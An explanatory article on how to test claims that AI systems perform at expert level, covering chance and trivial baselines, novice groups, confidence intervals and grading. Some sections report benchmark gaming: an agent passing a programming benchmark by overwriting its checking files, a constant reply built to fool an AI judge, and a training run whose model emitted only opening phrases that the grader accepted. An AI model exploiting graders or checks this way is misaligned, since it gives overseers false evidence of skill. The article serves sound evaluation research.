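# Testing claims of expert-level AI performance against novices, chance and repeated trials

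## What a claim of expert performance says and what could explain it away

Developers, journalists and governments often compare an AI system with people who trained for years to do the same work, such as physicians, chemists, programmers and research scientists. A claim that a system performs "at expert level" usually rests on a test that gives the system a set of questions or tasks and compares the share it gets right with a figure for human experts. Such tests are a form of AI model evaluation, which *AI Model Evaluation* (Hu, 2026) defines as measuring whether a model has a particular kind of ability or knowledge.

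In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Evaluators often treat expert human performance as the threshold for high competence in chemical and biological tests, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests.

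A system can reach a high score without expert ability by guessing, or because the test was easy, the experts were weak, the answers had leaked, the graders were lenient, or one run went unusually well. Evaluators rule out these explanations by checking who or what else gets the same score.

### The parts of a test

Most systems claimed to perform at expert level run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue text and respond to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes the model from the AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a user interface or a content filter. It defines an agent as an AI that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or using the web, with little or no human oversight.

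A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. In a small example from Hu, a researcher who wants to know whether a model can do mathematics writes 1,000 multiplication problems with three-digit numbers, has the model answer them, and reports its accuracy, the share it got right. The problems stand in for a wider ability that nobody can observe directly, and construct validity is psychologists' term for how well they measure that ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates poor construct validity with the AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

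A baseline is a score that someone or something else gets on the same benchmark. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, explains that baselines let a reader tell whether a score of, say, 10% is strong or poor. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

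A control is a comparison group or condition that lacks the one factor under study and otherwise resembles the group that has it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with a control group of novices who had only the internet, across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Comparisons like this are most reliable under random assignment, in which a chance procedure, such as a random number generator, decides who goes into each group. Talented or motivated participants are then equally likely to end up in either group, so a difference in performance too large to attribute to luck points to the factor under study.

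Zhang found that the novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. A confidence interval is a range around a measured value that allows for chance, such as which people took part or which questions came up. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. Uplift is the improvement in people's performance that access to an AI system causes. A ratio of 1 would mean no uplift, and the whole interval lies above 1, so chance variation is a poor explanation of the gap. The size of the gap remains uncertain, since the data are compatible with a factor below three and with one close to seven.

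### Two claims that need different comparisons

People use "expert level" for two different claims. The expert-level claim is that a system does a task about as well as qualified experts. The stronger expert-only claim adds that people without the expertise cannot do the task.

A system that spells everyday words as well as professional copy editors meets the expert-level claim but not the expert-only claim, because most adults who went to school can spell those words too. Comparing the system with copy editors is accurate, but it makes an ordinary skill sound rare. An evaluator needs experts to test the expert-level claim and novices as well to test the expert-only claim, because the evaluator can't tell from experts' scores how untrained people would have done.

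*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments and interpret the results, illustrates the difference. Each task has a naive baseline, which is a deliberately weak submission that any serious attempt should beat, and an expert baseline. For the expert baseline, *TasteVal* recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks, and at least two of them attempted each task under the same limits on time and computing power. The baseline is the best human attempt, so it is higher than a typical expert's result. A system that reaches it has good support for an expert-level claim. However, the design has no novice group, so it cannot show whether a clever graduate from another field would also have reached the expert baseline.

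The two claims also need different statistical evidence. The expert-only claim requires showing a large gap between people with the expertise and people without it, while the expert-level claim requires showing that the gap between the system and the experts is small, which is harder than it looks. If a model and a handful of experts answer 40 questions and the analysis detects no difference, it could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points because the sample is so small. Medical researchers have faced the same problem when trying to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one. In the reporting checklist for randomised trials in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) ask investigators to state whether they designed the trial to show superiority, equivalence or non-inferiority, but few announcements about expert-level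 AI are that specific.

Research on human expertise has long relied on the gap between experts and others. One of its main traditions defines expertise relative to novices, as *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* recounts. A classic study in that tradition showed players mid-game chess positions for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild the board. Experts did far better than beginners. A rival tradition, the expert-performance approach, also requires a gap. *Uncovering mechanisms in video game research* says that researchers must first show that some people perform reproducibly better than others on a standard task that represents the domain. Neither tradition can study expertise with a task that everybody does equally well, and for the same reason such a task cannot support the expert-only claim for an AI system.

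How hard it is to reach expert level depends on who counts as an expert. In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), on which a system is "competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults and "expert" only at the 90th. An unskilled human marks the bottom of the scale. A later Google DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), instead proposes comparing systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. That suits its purpose of measuring general intelligence, but it would be a weak test of medical expertise. A representative sample of a thousand adults contains very few specialists in any one disease, so a system could outscore 99% of the sample while trailing every specialist in it.

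Neither an expert-level claim nor an expert-only claim is enough to justify deploying a system. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that a benchmark result rarely supports a consequential claim in one step. An evaluator generalises from the test questions to other questions, then to new tasks, then to another site with its own staff and routines, and each step needs its own evidence. Both claims belong to the early steps because they concern a stated task under stated conditions.

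### Rival explanations and the controls that exclude them

Each rival explanation of a high score has a control that bears on it directly.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that would favour the rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Chance baseline: the score of random answers or random actions | Random answers score about as high |
| A test solvable without the skill | Trivial baseline: the score of a fixed strategy, such as always giving one answer or doing nothing | The fixed strategy scores about as high |
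| A task that novices can do | Novice group: people without the expertise who take the same test | Novices score about as high |
| Weak comparators | Properly recruited expert group: people with demonstrated expertise in the tested domain | Real experts score well above the original comparators |
| Help from the person using the system | Random assignment of people to work with or without the system | People without the system do about as well |
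| Biased grading | Blinding: graders do not know who or what produced an answer | The advantage shrinks once graders cannot tell |
| One lucky run | Repeated trials | The score drops or swings from run to run |
| Memorised answers | Unpublished tasks | The score drops on tasks that nobody could have seen |

These possibilities are realistic. Guessing is the oldest worry, and the statistician R. A. Fisher designed his tea-tasting test around it. Hu notes that language models have often succeeded on benchmarks by using heuristics, shortcuts learned from statistical associations in the data, without the generalisation that the benchmark was meant to test. Human baselines can also mislead, and Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found existing ones too poorly documented to support firm comparisons. A good result may also be a lucky run. Burnell and colleagues warn that a generative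 system can give very different results when it repeats the same task, especially when the task has many steps.

Memorised answers are the hardest of these to check after the fact. They can come from contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data or in sources available during the test. Hu points out that developers train models on enormous and often proprietary datasets, so an outsider frequently cannot find out whether a given question was included. The usual remedy is to keep the questions or the answers private from the start.

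Grading has become a problem because another language model often does it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample of answers. That check shows whether the grader agrees with people, but those people may share a bias with the grader if they can see which answers came from the AI system, so blinding is also required.

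No control can replace another. A model that has memorised the answers will beat random guessing and every novice, match the experts, and do the same on each rerun. A few lines of code produce a chance or trivial baseline, whereas *TasteVal* paid each of its experts to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before the task began. It makes sense to run the easy checks first, because a test that a fixed answer can pass is not worth an expert's time.

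### An invented example: what a score of 40% supports

In an invented example, a language model takes a diagnostic test of 400 patient descriptions. It chooses among the same four diseases for each patient and gets 160 right, or 40%.

Before any baseline arrives, the figure supports very little. It is an exact count for these 400 cases and an estimate for other cases like them. NIST's *New Report*, from the American standards institute, keeps these apart as benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. For the generalised figure, a simple method takes the standard deviation of the results and divides it by the square root of the number of questions. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard deviation is √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.49. Dividing by √400, which is 20, gives a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either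 way:

40% ± 4.8 points, or roughly 35% to 45%.

The evaluator now reveals that random guessing scores 25%, as expected with four equally likely choices. That is far below the interval, so the model's 40% still supports the claim that it does better than guessing. It remains unclear whether the model does so by using medical knowledge.

The next comparison is with a fixed answer. Someone who writes the most common disease for all 400 patients scores 38%, because 152 of them have it. The model got 160 right, which is only eight more and well within the margin of error. It may have learned only to favor the most common disease, or it may have real diagnostic skill and have got cases right across all four diseases. The total alone therefore doesn't support any claim about diagnosing, but a count of correct answers by disease would help to tell the two possibilities apart.

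Novices with no medical training then take the test and score 39%. On this evidence, the expert-only claim fails, because untrained people do about as well as the model. The expert-level claim is still untested, because no expert has taken the test yet.

The experts score 41%, one point above the model. The fixed answer, the novices, the model and the experts all score within three points of one another, a difference of at most twelve patients out of 400. Medical training hardly affects scores on this test, so matching the physicians is no sign of medical skill. A headline announcing that AI performs about as well as physicians would fit these scores but be nearly worthless. The test also has too few cases to show whether the one-point gap is real. Reducing the model's margin of error to one point either way would take about 9,200.

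If the novices had scored 27% instead of 39%, with everything else unchanged, untrained people would have done barely better than guessing. Experts would have outscored them by 14 points, and the model would have outscored them by 13. The expert-only claim would then be plausible again, because the test would seem to measure something that the model has and people without medical training lack.

The fixed answer still scores 38%, however, so a novice who knew only which disease was most common could have gone from 27% to 38% without reading any descriptions. Physicians may know that fact from practice, and the model may have read it somewhere. This one fact could explain most of the gap between novices and experts. The evaluator can test this by drawing a new set of cases in which each disease accounts for 100 of the 400 patients, so that any fixed answer scores 25%. If novices stay near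 27% while the model and the experts stay near 40%, the expert-only claim has survived its most serious challenge. If the model falls to 27% and the experts do not, the expert-level claim fails too.

Two items in the table do not apply here. The answers are multiple choice, so a grader cannot be lenient, and nobody helped the model. The evaluator still has to run the model again to rule out a lucky run, and confirm that the 400 patient descriptions had never appeared in print to rule out memorised answers.

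## What guessing and empty strategies score

The usual method of ruling out luck comes from a test Fisher described in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956, first published in 1935). A woman says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four each way, and serves them in random order. The woman knows there are four of each and has to sort them into two groups.

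Fisher calculated how often someone who tastes no difference would still sort all eight cups correctly. There are 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways to pick four cups one after another. Each set of four can be picked in 24 different orders, so there are 1,680 / 24 = 70 different sets. Only one set is right, so a guesser has a 1 in 70 chance, or 1.4%.

A sort with one cup of each kind in the wrong group is far less impressive. The taster can pick three right cups out of four in 4 ways and one wrong cup out of four in 4 ways, so 16 of the 70 possible sorts look like this. Fisher added the perfect sort because the question is how often a guesser would do at least this well, which makes 17 in 70, or 24%. A result is commonly called statistically significant only if guessing would do at least as well less than 5% of the time, so she has to get every cup right. With twelve cups, she could misplace one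 cup of each kind and still meet this threshold, since a guesser would do at least that well in only 37 of 924 sorts, or 4.0%.

Fisher gave the name "null hypothesis" to the assumption that she cannot taste any difference. An experiment can disprove this assumption but never prove it, because if she fails, she may have no skill or only a slight one that eight cups could not reveal.

The figure of 1 in 70 also depends on the random order. If every milk-first cup happened to contain sugar, a taster could separate the two groups by sweetness and guess which was which. She would then sort all eight cups correctly half the time. A benchmark whose questions contain an accidental clue has the same fault.

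Fisher also warned about repetition. A guesser who takes the eight-cup test ten times has a 13% chance of at least one perfect sort, so a single success means little if the report omits the nine failures. Two or more perfect sorts in ten would be good evidence of skill, since luck produces that less than 1% of the time, but the calculation is valid only if it includes every attempt.

### Longer tests

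Most benchmarks do not tell the candidate how many answers of each kind to expect. Fisher considered a similar version of his test, in which the experimenter tosses a coin for each cup. Eight cups then give 2⁸ = 256 equally likely sequences. One matches a guesser's answers exactly and eight differ in a single cup, so the chance of getting at least seven right is 9 in 256, or 3.5%.

The same reasoning covers any number of questions. If a guesser has probability p of getting each of n questions right, the probability of at least k right answers is

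Σ (from j = k to n) of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j questions are right. This is the binomial distribution, and the binomial test checks whether the probability falls below the chosen threshold.

On a test of 40 questions with four options each, a guesser gets 10 right on average, 15 or more with probability 5.4%, and 16 or more with probability 2.6%. A candidate therefore needs 16 right, or 40%, to pass the 5% threshold. On 400 such questions, about 115 right, or 29%, would be enough.

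The formula treats every answer as a separate guess. A model that guesses wrongly about a patient and then answers five linked questions in line with that guess has in effect guessed only once, so its total score will vary more than the formula predicts.

### Chance in different answer formats

The chance baseline depends on what counts as a right answer.

| Answer format | Chance of a right answer by guessing | Examples |
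|---|---|---|
| One correct option among m | 1/m | 25% with four options, 20% with five |
| n true/false statements, all of which must be right | (1/2)ⁿ | 6.25% with four statements, about 0.1% with ten |
| A number or a name, with no options given | Close to zero if many answers are plausible | A fixed answer may still do better |

The 1/m rule holds even if the correct answer is usually option A, because a random guess matches it one time in m wherever it is. If the questions in a test differ in length, the test's chance baseline is the average of the baselines for each question. For example, a test in which half the questions have four statements and half have ten has a baseline of about 3.2%.

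Scores on all-or-nothing questions are hard to interpret at a glance. Novices scored 5.1% on a virology test in this format, which would be very poor on an ordinary multiple-choice test but is near chance for questions with four or five statements. A candidate who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently, gets only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of ten-statement questions fully right, but that is about a hundred times the score expected from guessing.

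Scores from different formats become easier to compare after a correction:

corrected score = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

The formula assumes that a test-taker knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses the rest. The observed score is then s + (1 − s) × chance, and solving for s gives the corrected score. A score of 70% is corrected to 40% with two options per question and to 63% with five. The assumption is crude because real candidates often rule out one or two options and guess among the others, and the formula then counts their partial knowledge as full knowledge of some answers.

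Uniform guessing is also a weak baseline when some answers are more common than others. The majority-class baseline is the score from always giving the most common answer. If 5% of patients have a disease, always answering "no" is right 95% of the time, while tossing a coin is right 50% of the time. In the invented diagnostic test with a 40% score, correcting for four-way guessing gives 0.20, but correcting for the 38% scored by always naming the most common disease gives only 0.03.

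One remedy is to report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on patients who have the disease and on patients who don't. Giving every patient the same answer then scores 50%. Another remedy is to use a test with roughly equal numbers of yes and no answers. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) uses 1,852 questions on whether an X-ray shows a particular finding, and always answering no gets 52.0% of them right.

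### The best of many attempts

A language model's score can change a lot with the prompt, the instructions it's given, so researchers often try many prompts and report the best score. In *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, Yauney and Mimno (2024) argued that it's unfair to compare that score with the average random guesser's. They proposed comparing it with the best score from an equal number of random guessers, which they called the maximum random baseline.

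Let F(k) be the probability that one random guesser gets at most k of the n questions right. All t guessers stay at or below k with probability F(k)ᵗ, so the best of them gets more than k right with probability 1 − F(k)ᵗ. The average of a count equals the sum of the probabilities that it exceeds 0, 1, 2 and so on. Dividing by n turns the count into an accuracy:

expected best accuracy = (1/n) × Σ (from k = 0 to n − 1) of [1 − F(k)ᵗ]

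With 100 two-option questions and ten attempts, the terms of the sum stay near 1 up to about k = 50, because the best of ten guessers almost always gets more than 50 right. The term is about 0.50 at k = 57 and 0.01 at k = 65. The sum is about 57.5, so the baseline rises from 50% to nearly 58%. Repeated guessing raises the baseline much less on longer tests. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 attempts for the best guesser to reach the same accuracy.

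Yauney and Mimno tried this on six fairly small language models and 16 tasks, with 200 prompts for each combination. The prompts were few-shot, meaning each contained a handful of solved examples, and the researchers varied the examples. The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 (22.0%) it failed to beat the best of 200 random guessers.

That share is probably higher than in published work generally, since Yauney and Mimno had deliberately compressed the models to make the tasks hard. When they rechecked results from two other research teams, between 3.3% and 9.8% of the scores above ordinary chance failed the stricter bar. Readers often cannot apply that bar themselves because papers leave out how many prompts were tried. In a random sample of 20 conference papers on few-shot prompting, three reported the best of several prompts, and only one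 of the three gave the number of tries.

A score of 60 on 100 two-option questions looks significant if only one person took the test, because someone guessing would get 60 or more right with probability 2.8%. It does not look significant if it is the best of ten people's scores, because the probability that at least one of ten guessers gets 60 or more right is 1 − 0.972¹⁰, or about 25%.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but attempts with different prompts on the same model usually aren't. Ten similar prompts may produce nearly the same answers, in which case the model has had fewer than ten independent attempts and the threshold is somewhat too high. A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it once on a fresh set, where the ordinary chance baseline applies.

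### Agents that do nothing

A fixed strategy can score far above chance without any skill. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from τ-bench, which tests how well AI agents handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. Some requests are impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. The benchmark counts these tasks as passed if the company's records are unchanged at the end, so an agent that does nothing passes them.

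An agent that does nothing passes every impossible task because it leaves the records unchanged. Impossible tasks make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. The idle agent therefore scored higher on the airline tasks than an agent running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which passed 35%.

This doesn't mean that the GPT-4o agent was worse than useless. It must have either completed some requests that required action or done well at refusing the impossible ones, but the pooled score doesn't show which. If the benchmark reported the two groups of tasks separately, the idle agent would score 100% on the impossible requests and close to zero on the others, making it clear that it isn't a good booking agent.

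Doing nothing is one of several empty strategies that can score points. τ-bench graded 2% of its airline tasks and 3.6% of its shop tasks by checking whether a piece of text from the database appeared anywhere in the agent's reply, so an agent could pass them by printing the whole database. In WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites, some questions have no valid answer, and the language model that graded them accepted an empty reply as correct. On SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work by overwriting the files that checked its code.

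Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass through a shortcut, without the skill being tested, or tasks that a capable agent could not pass. Because these flaws are in the tests, they also affect the results of any newer model tested on the same versions.

### One reply to every question

A program that gives the same reply to everything is the counterpart of the idle agent for written answers. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) called this a null model and entered null models in AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares a candidate's answers to 805 instructions with a reference model's and picks the better answer to each.

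Zheng and colleagues tested several replies that praised their own quality or asked for a good grade, giving the same reply to every instruction. The judge preferred these to the reference answers less than 1% of the time. But another constant reply, designed to confuse the judge, reached a win rate of 86.5% after adjustment for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified entry from a real model at the time. A human reader would have given that reply no credit, because it didn't respond to any of the instructions.

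An evaluator who had tried only the plain replies would have concluded that the grading was sound, so the score of one constant reply is only a lower limit on what empty strategies can get. The plain replies are the relevant test for a developer who doesn't intend to cheat, and AlpacaEval 2.0 passed it. Once a high place on a leaderboard is worth money, the evaluator also has to consider replies designed to score well.

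Graders can also fail without anybody trying to fool them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) began with a failed training run. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and produced only opening phrases such as "Solution", and the language model grading it kept marking these as correct. Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten empty replies, including a blank space, a colon and the words "Thought process:". Each judge saw the question and the correct answer, and had to say whether the reply matched that answer.

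The right number of acceptances is zero. On a set of questions from many subjects, the judges accepted these shares:

| Judge | Average over the ten replies | Most successful reply |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

A system that wrote nothing but an opening phrase could score around 70% on a test of general knowledge with the second of these judges, and close to zero with the last two. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, but a check with ten fixed strings is easy to repeat. Zhao and colleagues found that the problem shrank considerably when the judge compared the reply with the correct answer without seeing the question. Asking the judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several gradings, did not reliably help.

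### Answering without the image

A model may earn points on a test by using a different ability from the one the test claims to measure. In medical image tests, for example, each question comes with a picture that the candidate is supposed to read. An evaluator can remove the picture and see how much of the score remains. Unlike an idle agent, a model tested this way can still use all its knowledge and lacks only the picture.

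*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on questions from two medical journals, with and without the images. Removing the images lowered its score from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*.

A model can have a legitimate reason for scoring well without the image. Many of these questions describe the patient's age, symptoms and history, and a physician could often name the likely disease from the description. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. Often the text was little more than "What is the diagnosis?" with five options. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the image. Without it, GPT-5 got 37.7% right, or 66 questions, while guessing would average 35 and almost never reach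 66.

They then tested why the models scored above chance without images. When they shuffled the options, GPT-5's score without images fell from 37.7% to 32.0%. When they replaced all four wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions, it fell to 20.0%, exactly chance. With the image present, the same replacement raised the score to 90.9%, as expected when the wrong answers are absurd. The original set of options therefore seems to have contained the clue. The models may have recognised the set from a published copy of the question, or inferred which diagnosis a question writer would surround with those alternatives, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

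A missing-input control can mislead when a model refuses to answer. In the study, GPT-4o scored 3.4% without images, far below chance, because it usually refused. Its chance-corrected score was −0.21, although refusing was arguably the right response. To measure how much the text alone reveals about the answers, an evaluator has to count refusals separately or require an answer.

Scores below chance can have more ordinary causes. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) reports that two small models both fell to 21.9% on four-option questions when the images were removed, and attributes this to the models defaulting to the most frequent answer position. That can't have been the position most often correct in that test, since always choosing that one would score at least 25%. But the identical scores suggest that both models had settled on the same letter. Three other models still scored between 32% and 37%,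 so the questions did contain some usable text, although the first two models' scores alone would have suggested otherwise.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, tested four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks with and without the images or videos. Without them, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. They rarely objected to the missing material, and many described details of pictures that nobody had supplied, hence the title.

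The 70–80% figure includes what pure guessing would earn. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 61.5% right with images and 43.8% (456 questions) without them, so it kept 71% of its score. Blind guessing would score 20%, about a third of GPT-5.1's score with images. After the chance correction, GPT-5.1 scores 0.52 with images and 0.30 without, so it still keeps 57%.

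The most damaging result for claims of expert-level performance comes from ReXVQA, a very large set of questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it further on the public questions, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out part of the benchmark, it outscored all the leading image-reading models and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The comparison was uneven because the model had been trained on hundreds of thousands of questions in the same style and the radiologists hadn't. Still, if a model can beat radiologists on this test without seeing an X-ray, another system's win over radiologists on it is poor evidence that the system reads X-rays well.

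*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* found a milder version of the same result. On the yes/no questions about findings, a text-only model scored 57.5%, compared with 52.0% for always answering no and 72.2% for a reference model that used only the image, so the image clearly mattered. But on the questions they had in common, the text-only model beat two models that had the X-rays, by 4.6 and 10.1 points.

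How the evaluator removes the image affects the model's score. Evaluators commonly tell the model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with silently leaving the image out, and GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when told to guess. The usual control may therefore understate how well a model can score without the images, so it seems sensible to run both versions and report the higher score.

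Overall scores can also hide what happened on individual questions. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese licensing examinations for several medical professions, tests models on each of 2,579 questions with and without the image and sorts the results into four groups: right both times, right only with the image, right only without it, and wrong both times. The change in accuracy from adding images is the share right only with the image minus the share right only without it. A model that gains 15% of the questions with images and loses 5% has the same net change as one that gains 10% and loses none, but images mislead the first model more often.

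To remove questions that can be answered without the image, Asadi and colleagues tested three models on the text alone and deleted every question that at least one of them got right. This left only 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images dropped from 61.5% to 15.4%. Much of this drop is a selection effect. Three models guessing independently among five options would get at least one right answer on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, even if the text contained no clues. The procedure therefore deletes questions answered by luck along with those whose text gives away the answer. It keeps the questions that all three models tend to get wrong, which helps to explain how a model with images can score below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues advise against treating the new scores as absolute and recommend them only for comparing the models used to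 filter the questions.

### An empty strategy for an open-ended task

When the task is to write a report, design an experiment or repair a program, there is no 1/m to calculate. The evaluator has to build the unskilled candidate and put its work through the same grading as everybody else's. The naive baseline in *TasteVal* is one example. A fuller set would include these:

1. An empty submission, or for an agent, one that ends the task at once and leaves everything as it was.
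2. A generic reply that someone writes after learning the type of task but before seeing any particular one, and submits for all of them.
3. A reply that repeats the question, or that lists every plausible answer.
4. Random actions from the list that the agent may take, repeated enough times to give an average.
5. The full system without the material that the task is about, such as the image, the data file or the patient's history.

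The highest of these scores is the trivial baseline. It should come from running the real grader, not from an estimate of its output, because nothing in the task descriptions hinted at the grading failures in WebArena and in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

Suppose an AI system writes treatment plans for 50 patients, and physicians mark each plan against a list of ten points. The system averages 6.0. The evaluator then submits the same plan for all 50 patients, recommending a full history, routine blood tests, a referral if the symptoms persist and another appointment in two weeks. This plan averages 3.5 because most of the lists include these recommendations. The system's corrected score is (6.0 − 3.5) / (10 − 3.5), or 0.38. The evaluator also learns which points any cautious plan would earn, and can mark those separately from the points that depend on the patient.

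### Forecasters who know nothing

Human experts do not always beat guessing or simple strategies either. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the political psychologist Philip Tetlock, reports predictions from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. The experts assigned probabilities to possible outcomes, typically three, such as whether something would stay the same, increase or decrease. Tetlock compared them with a forecaster who gave every outcome the same probability, which he likened to a chimpanzee throwing darts, and with simple rules that assumed past frequencies or recent trends would continue.

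Tetlock's experts as a group did little better than random guessing, though some were clearly better than others. They did not clearly outperform the simple rules in any field. If Tetlock had compared them only with random guessing, the better experts would have looked moderately skilled, and he would have missed that a rule with no knowledge of politics did as well.

Whether a forecaster appears skilled can depend on the baseline. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores about 0.33. If only 10% of the events happen, always saying 0% scores 0.10 and always saying 10% scores 0.09. A forecaster who scores 0.12 on those events does much better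 than random guessing but worse than always saying 0% or 10%.

ForecastBench, a benchmark that tests AI systems on questions about future events, includes dummy forecasters alongside its models and human forecasters. One always answers 50%, and another answers at random. They are easy to run. Nobody knows the outcomes when the forecasts are made, so a model can't beat them by memorising the answers.

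### How little it takes to beat chance

A result can be unlikely to come from guessing and still be of no practical use. On 10,000 two-option questions, a guesser gets 5,100 or more right only about 2.3% of the time. A model with 51% accuracy therefore passes the usual threshold, but its corrected score is only 0.02. The small probability is evidence that the model has some skill, but it doesn't measure how much, and longer tests can detect even smaller skills.

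Passing every trivial baseline does not show where the skill came from. An adult who has never studied medicine may know that an irregular, darkening mole is a bad sign. When judging photographs of skin, that person could well beat random guessing, always giving the most common answer, and a model that never saw the pictures. A dermatologist would beat these baselines too, so passing them does not distinguish the novice from the expert.

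## Novice groups and how to match them

Testing a novice group shows whether a task requires expertise. If people without that expertise score about as well as the experts, the claim that only experts can do the task fails.

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg published a classic example in *The Effectiveness of Clinicians' Judgments* (1959). In the Bender-Gestalt test, patients copy geometric figures, and psychologists of the time looked for signs of brain damage in the drawings. Goldberg asked clinical psychologists and secretaries to identify the patients with brain damage from their drawings, and the secretaries did about as well as the psychologists. A computer program as accurate as those psychologists could truthfully have been called expert-level, even though secretaries with no training did about as well.

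Leli and Filskov's 1984 paper, *Clinical Detection of Intellectual Deterioration Associated with Brain Damage*, reported a similar result with a different test. Five experienced clinical psychologists and five interns judged whether the intelligence-test results of 24 people, half of whom had brain damage, showed signs of it. The psychologists as a group got 14 cases right (58.3%) and the interns got 15 (62.5%).

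Leli and Filskov counted a group as right on a case only if at least four of its five members were right. Five people tossing coins would meet that standard about 19% of the time (6 of 32 possible outcomes), so the chance baseline is well below 50%. The two groups are still comparable because the same rule applied to both, but 24 cases are too few to show that experience makes no difference. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from the psychologists scoring about 32 points lower than the interns to about 23 points higher. The interns were less experienced than the psychologists but not untrained, since they had taken a course in intelligence testing.

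### Who counts as a novice

Whether someone is a novice depends on the task, so a heart surgeon is a novice at comparing fingerprints. The evaluator therefore has to decide which knowledge or practice the novices must lack and then screen for it, for example by asking about courses and past jobs. If the novice group for a virology test includes biology graduates, it may contain people with half the relevant knowledge.

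Novices usually differ from experts in other ways too, and these can produce a gap in scores on their own.

| Novice group | What they often lack besides the expertise |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | Higher education, practice with tests, a reason to try hard |
| University students | Work experience, a professional's care and patience |
| Adults with the same level of education as the experts | Experience of similar work |
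| Specialists in a neighbouring field | Little else, but some of their own skill may carry over |
| Trainees in the same field | Little else, but they already have part of the expertise |

The claim that only experts can do a task fails if a sizeable group of people without the expertise can do it, so the most demanding test uses able and motivated novices. Bored volunteers may fail at a task that a capable engineer without the expertise might complete in a weekend.

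The number of novices matters as well. If a share q of all novices could do a task, the probability that n randomly chosen novices all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the upper limit on q at 95% confidence. If one novice is tested and fails, the limit is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. If ten novices all fail, up to 26% of novices might still be able to do the task. The limit falls to about 8% after 37 failures and 1% after 300.

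### Making the groups alike

Matching means making the groups alike in everything except the factor under study. In an invented example, experts average 80% on a test and novices average 50%. All the experts have university degrees, but only a third of the novices do. The novices with degrees average 60% and the others 45%. If the evaluator compares the experts only with the novices who have degrees, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 20. The other ten points reflected education or something associated with it, such as practice at taking tests.

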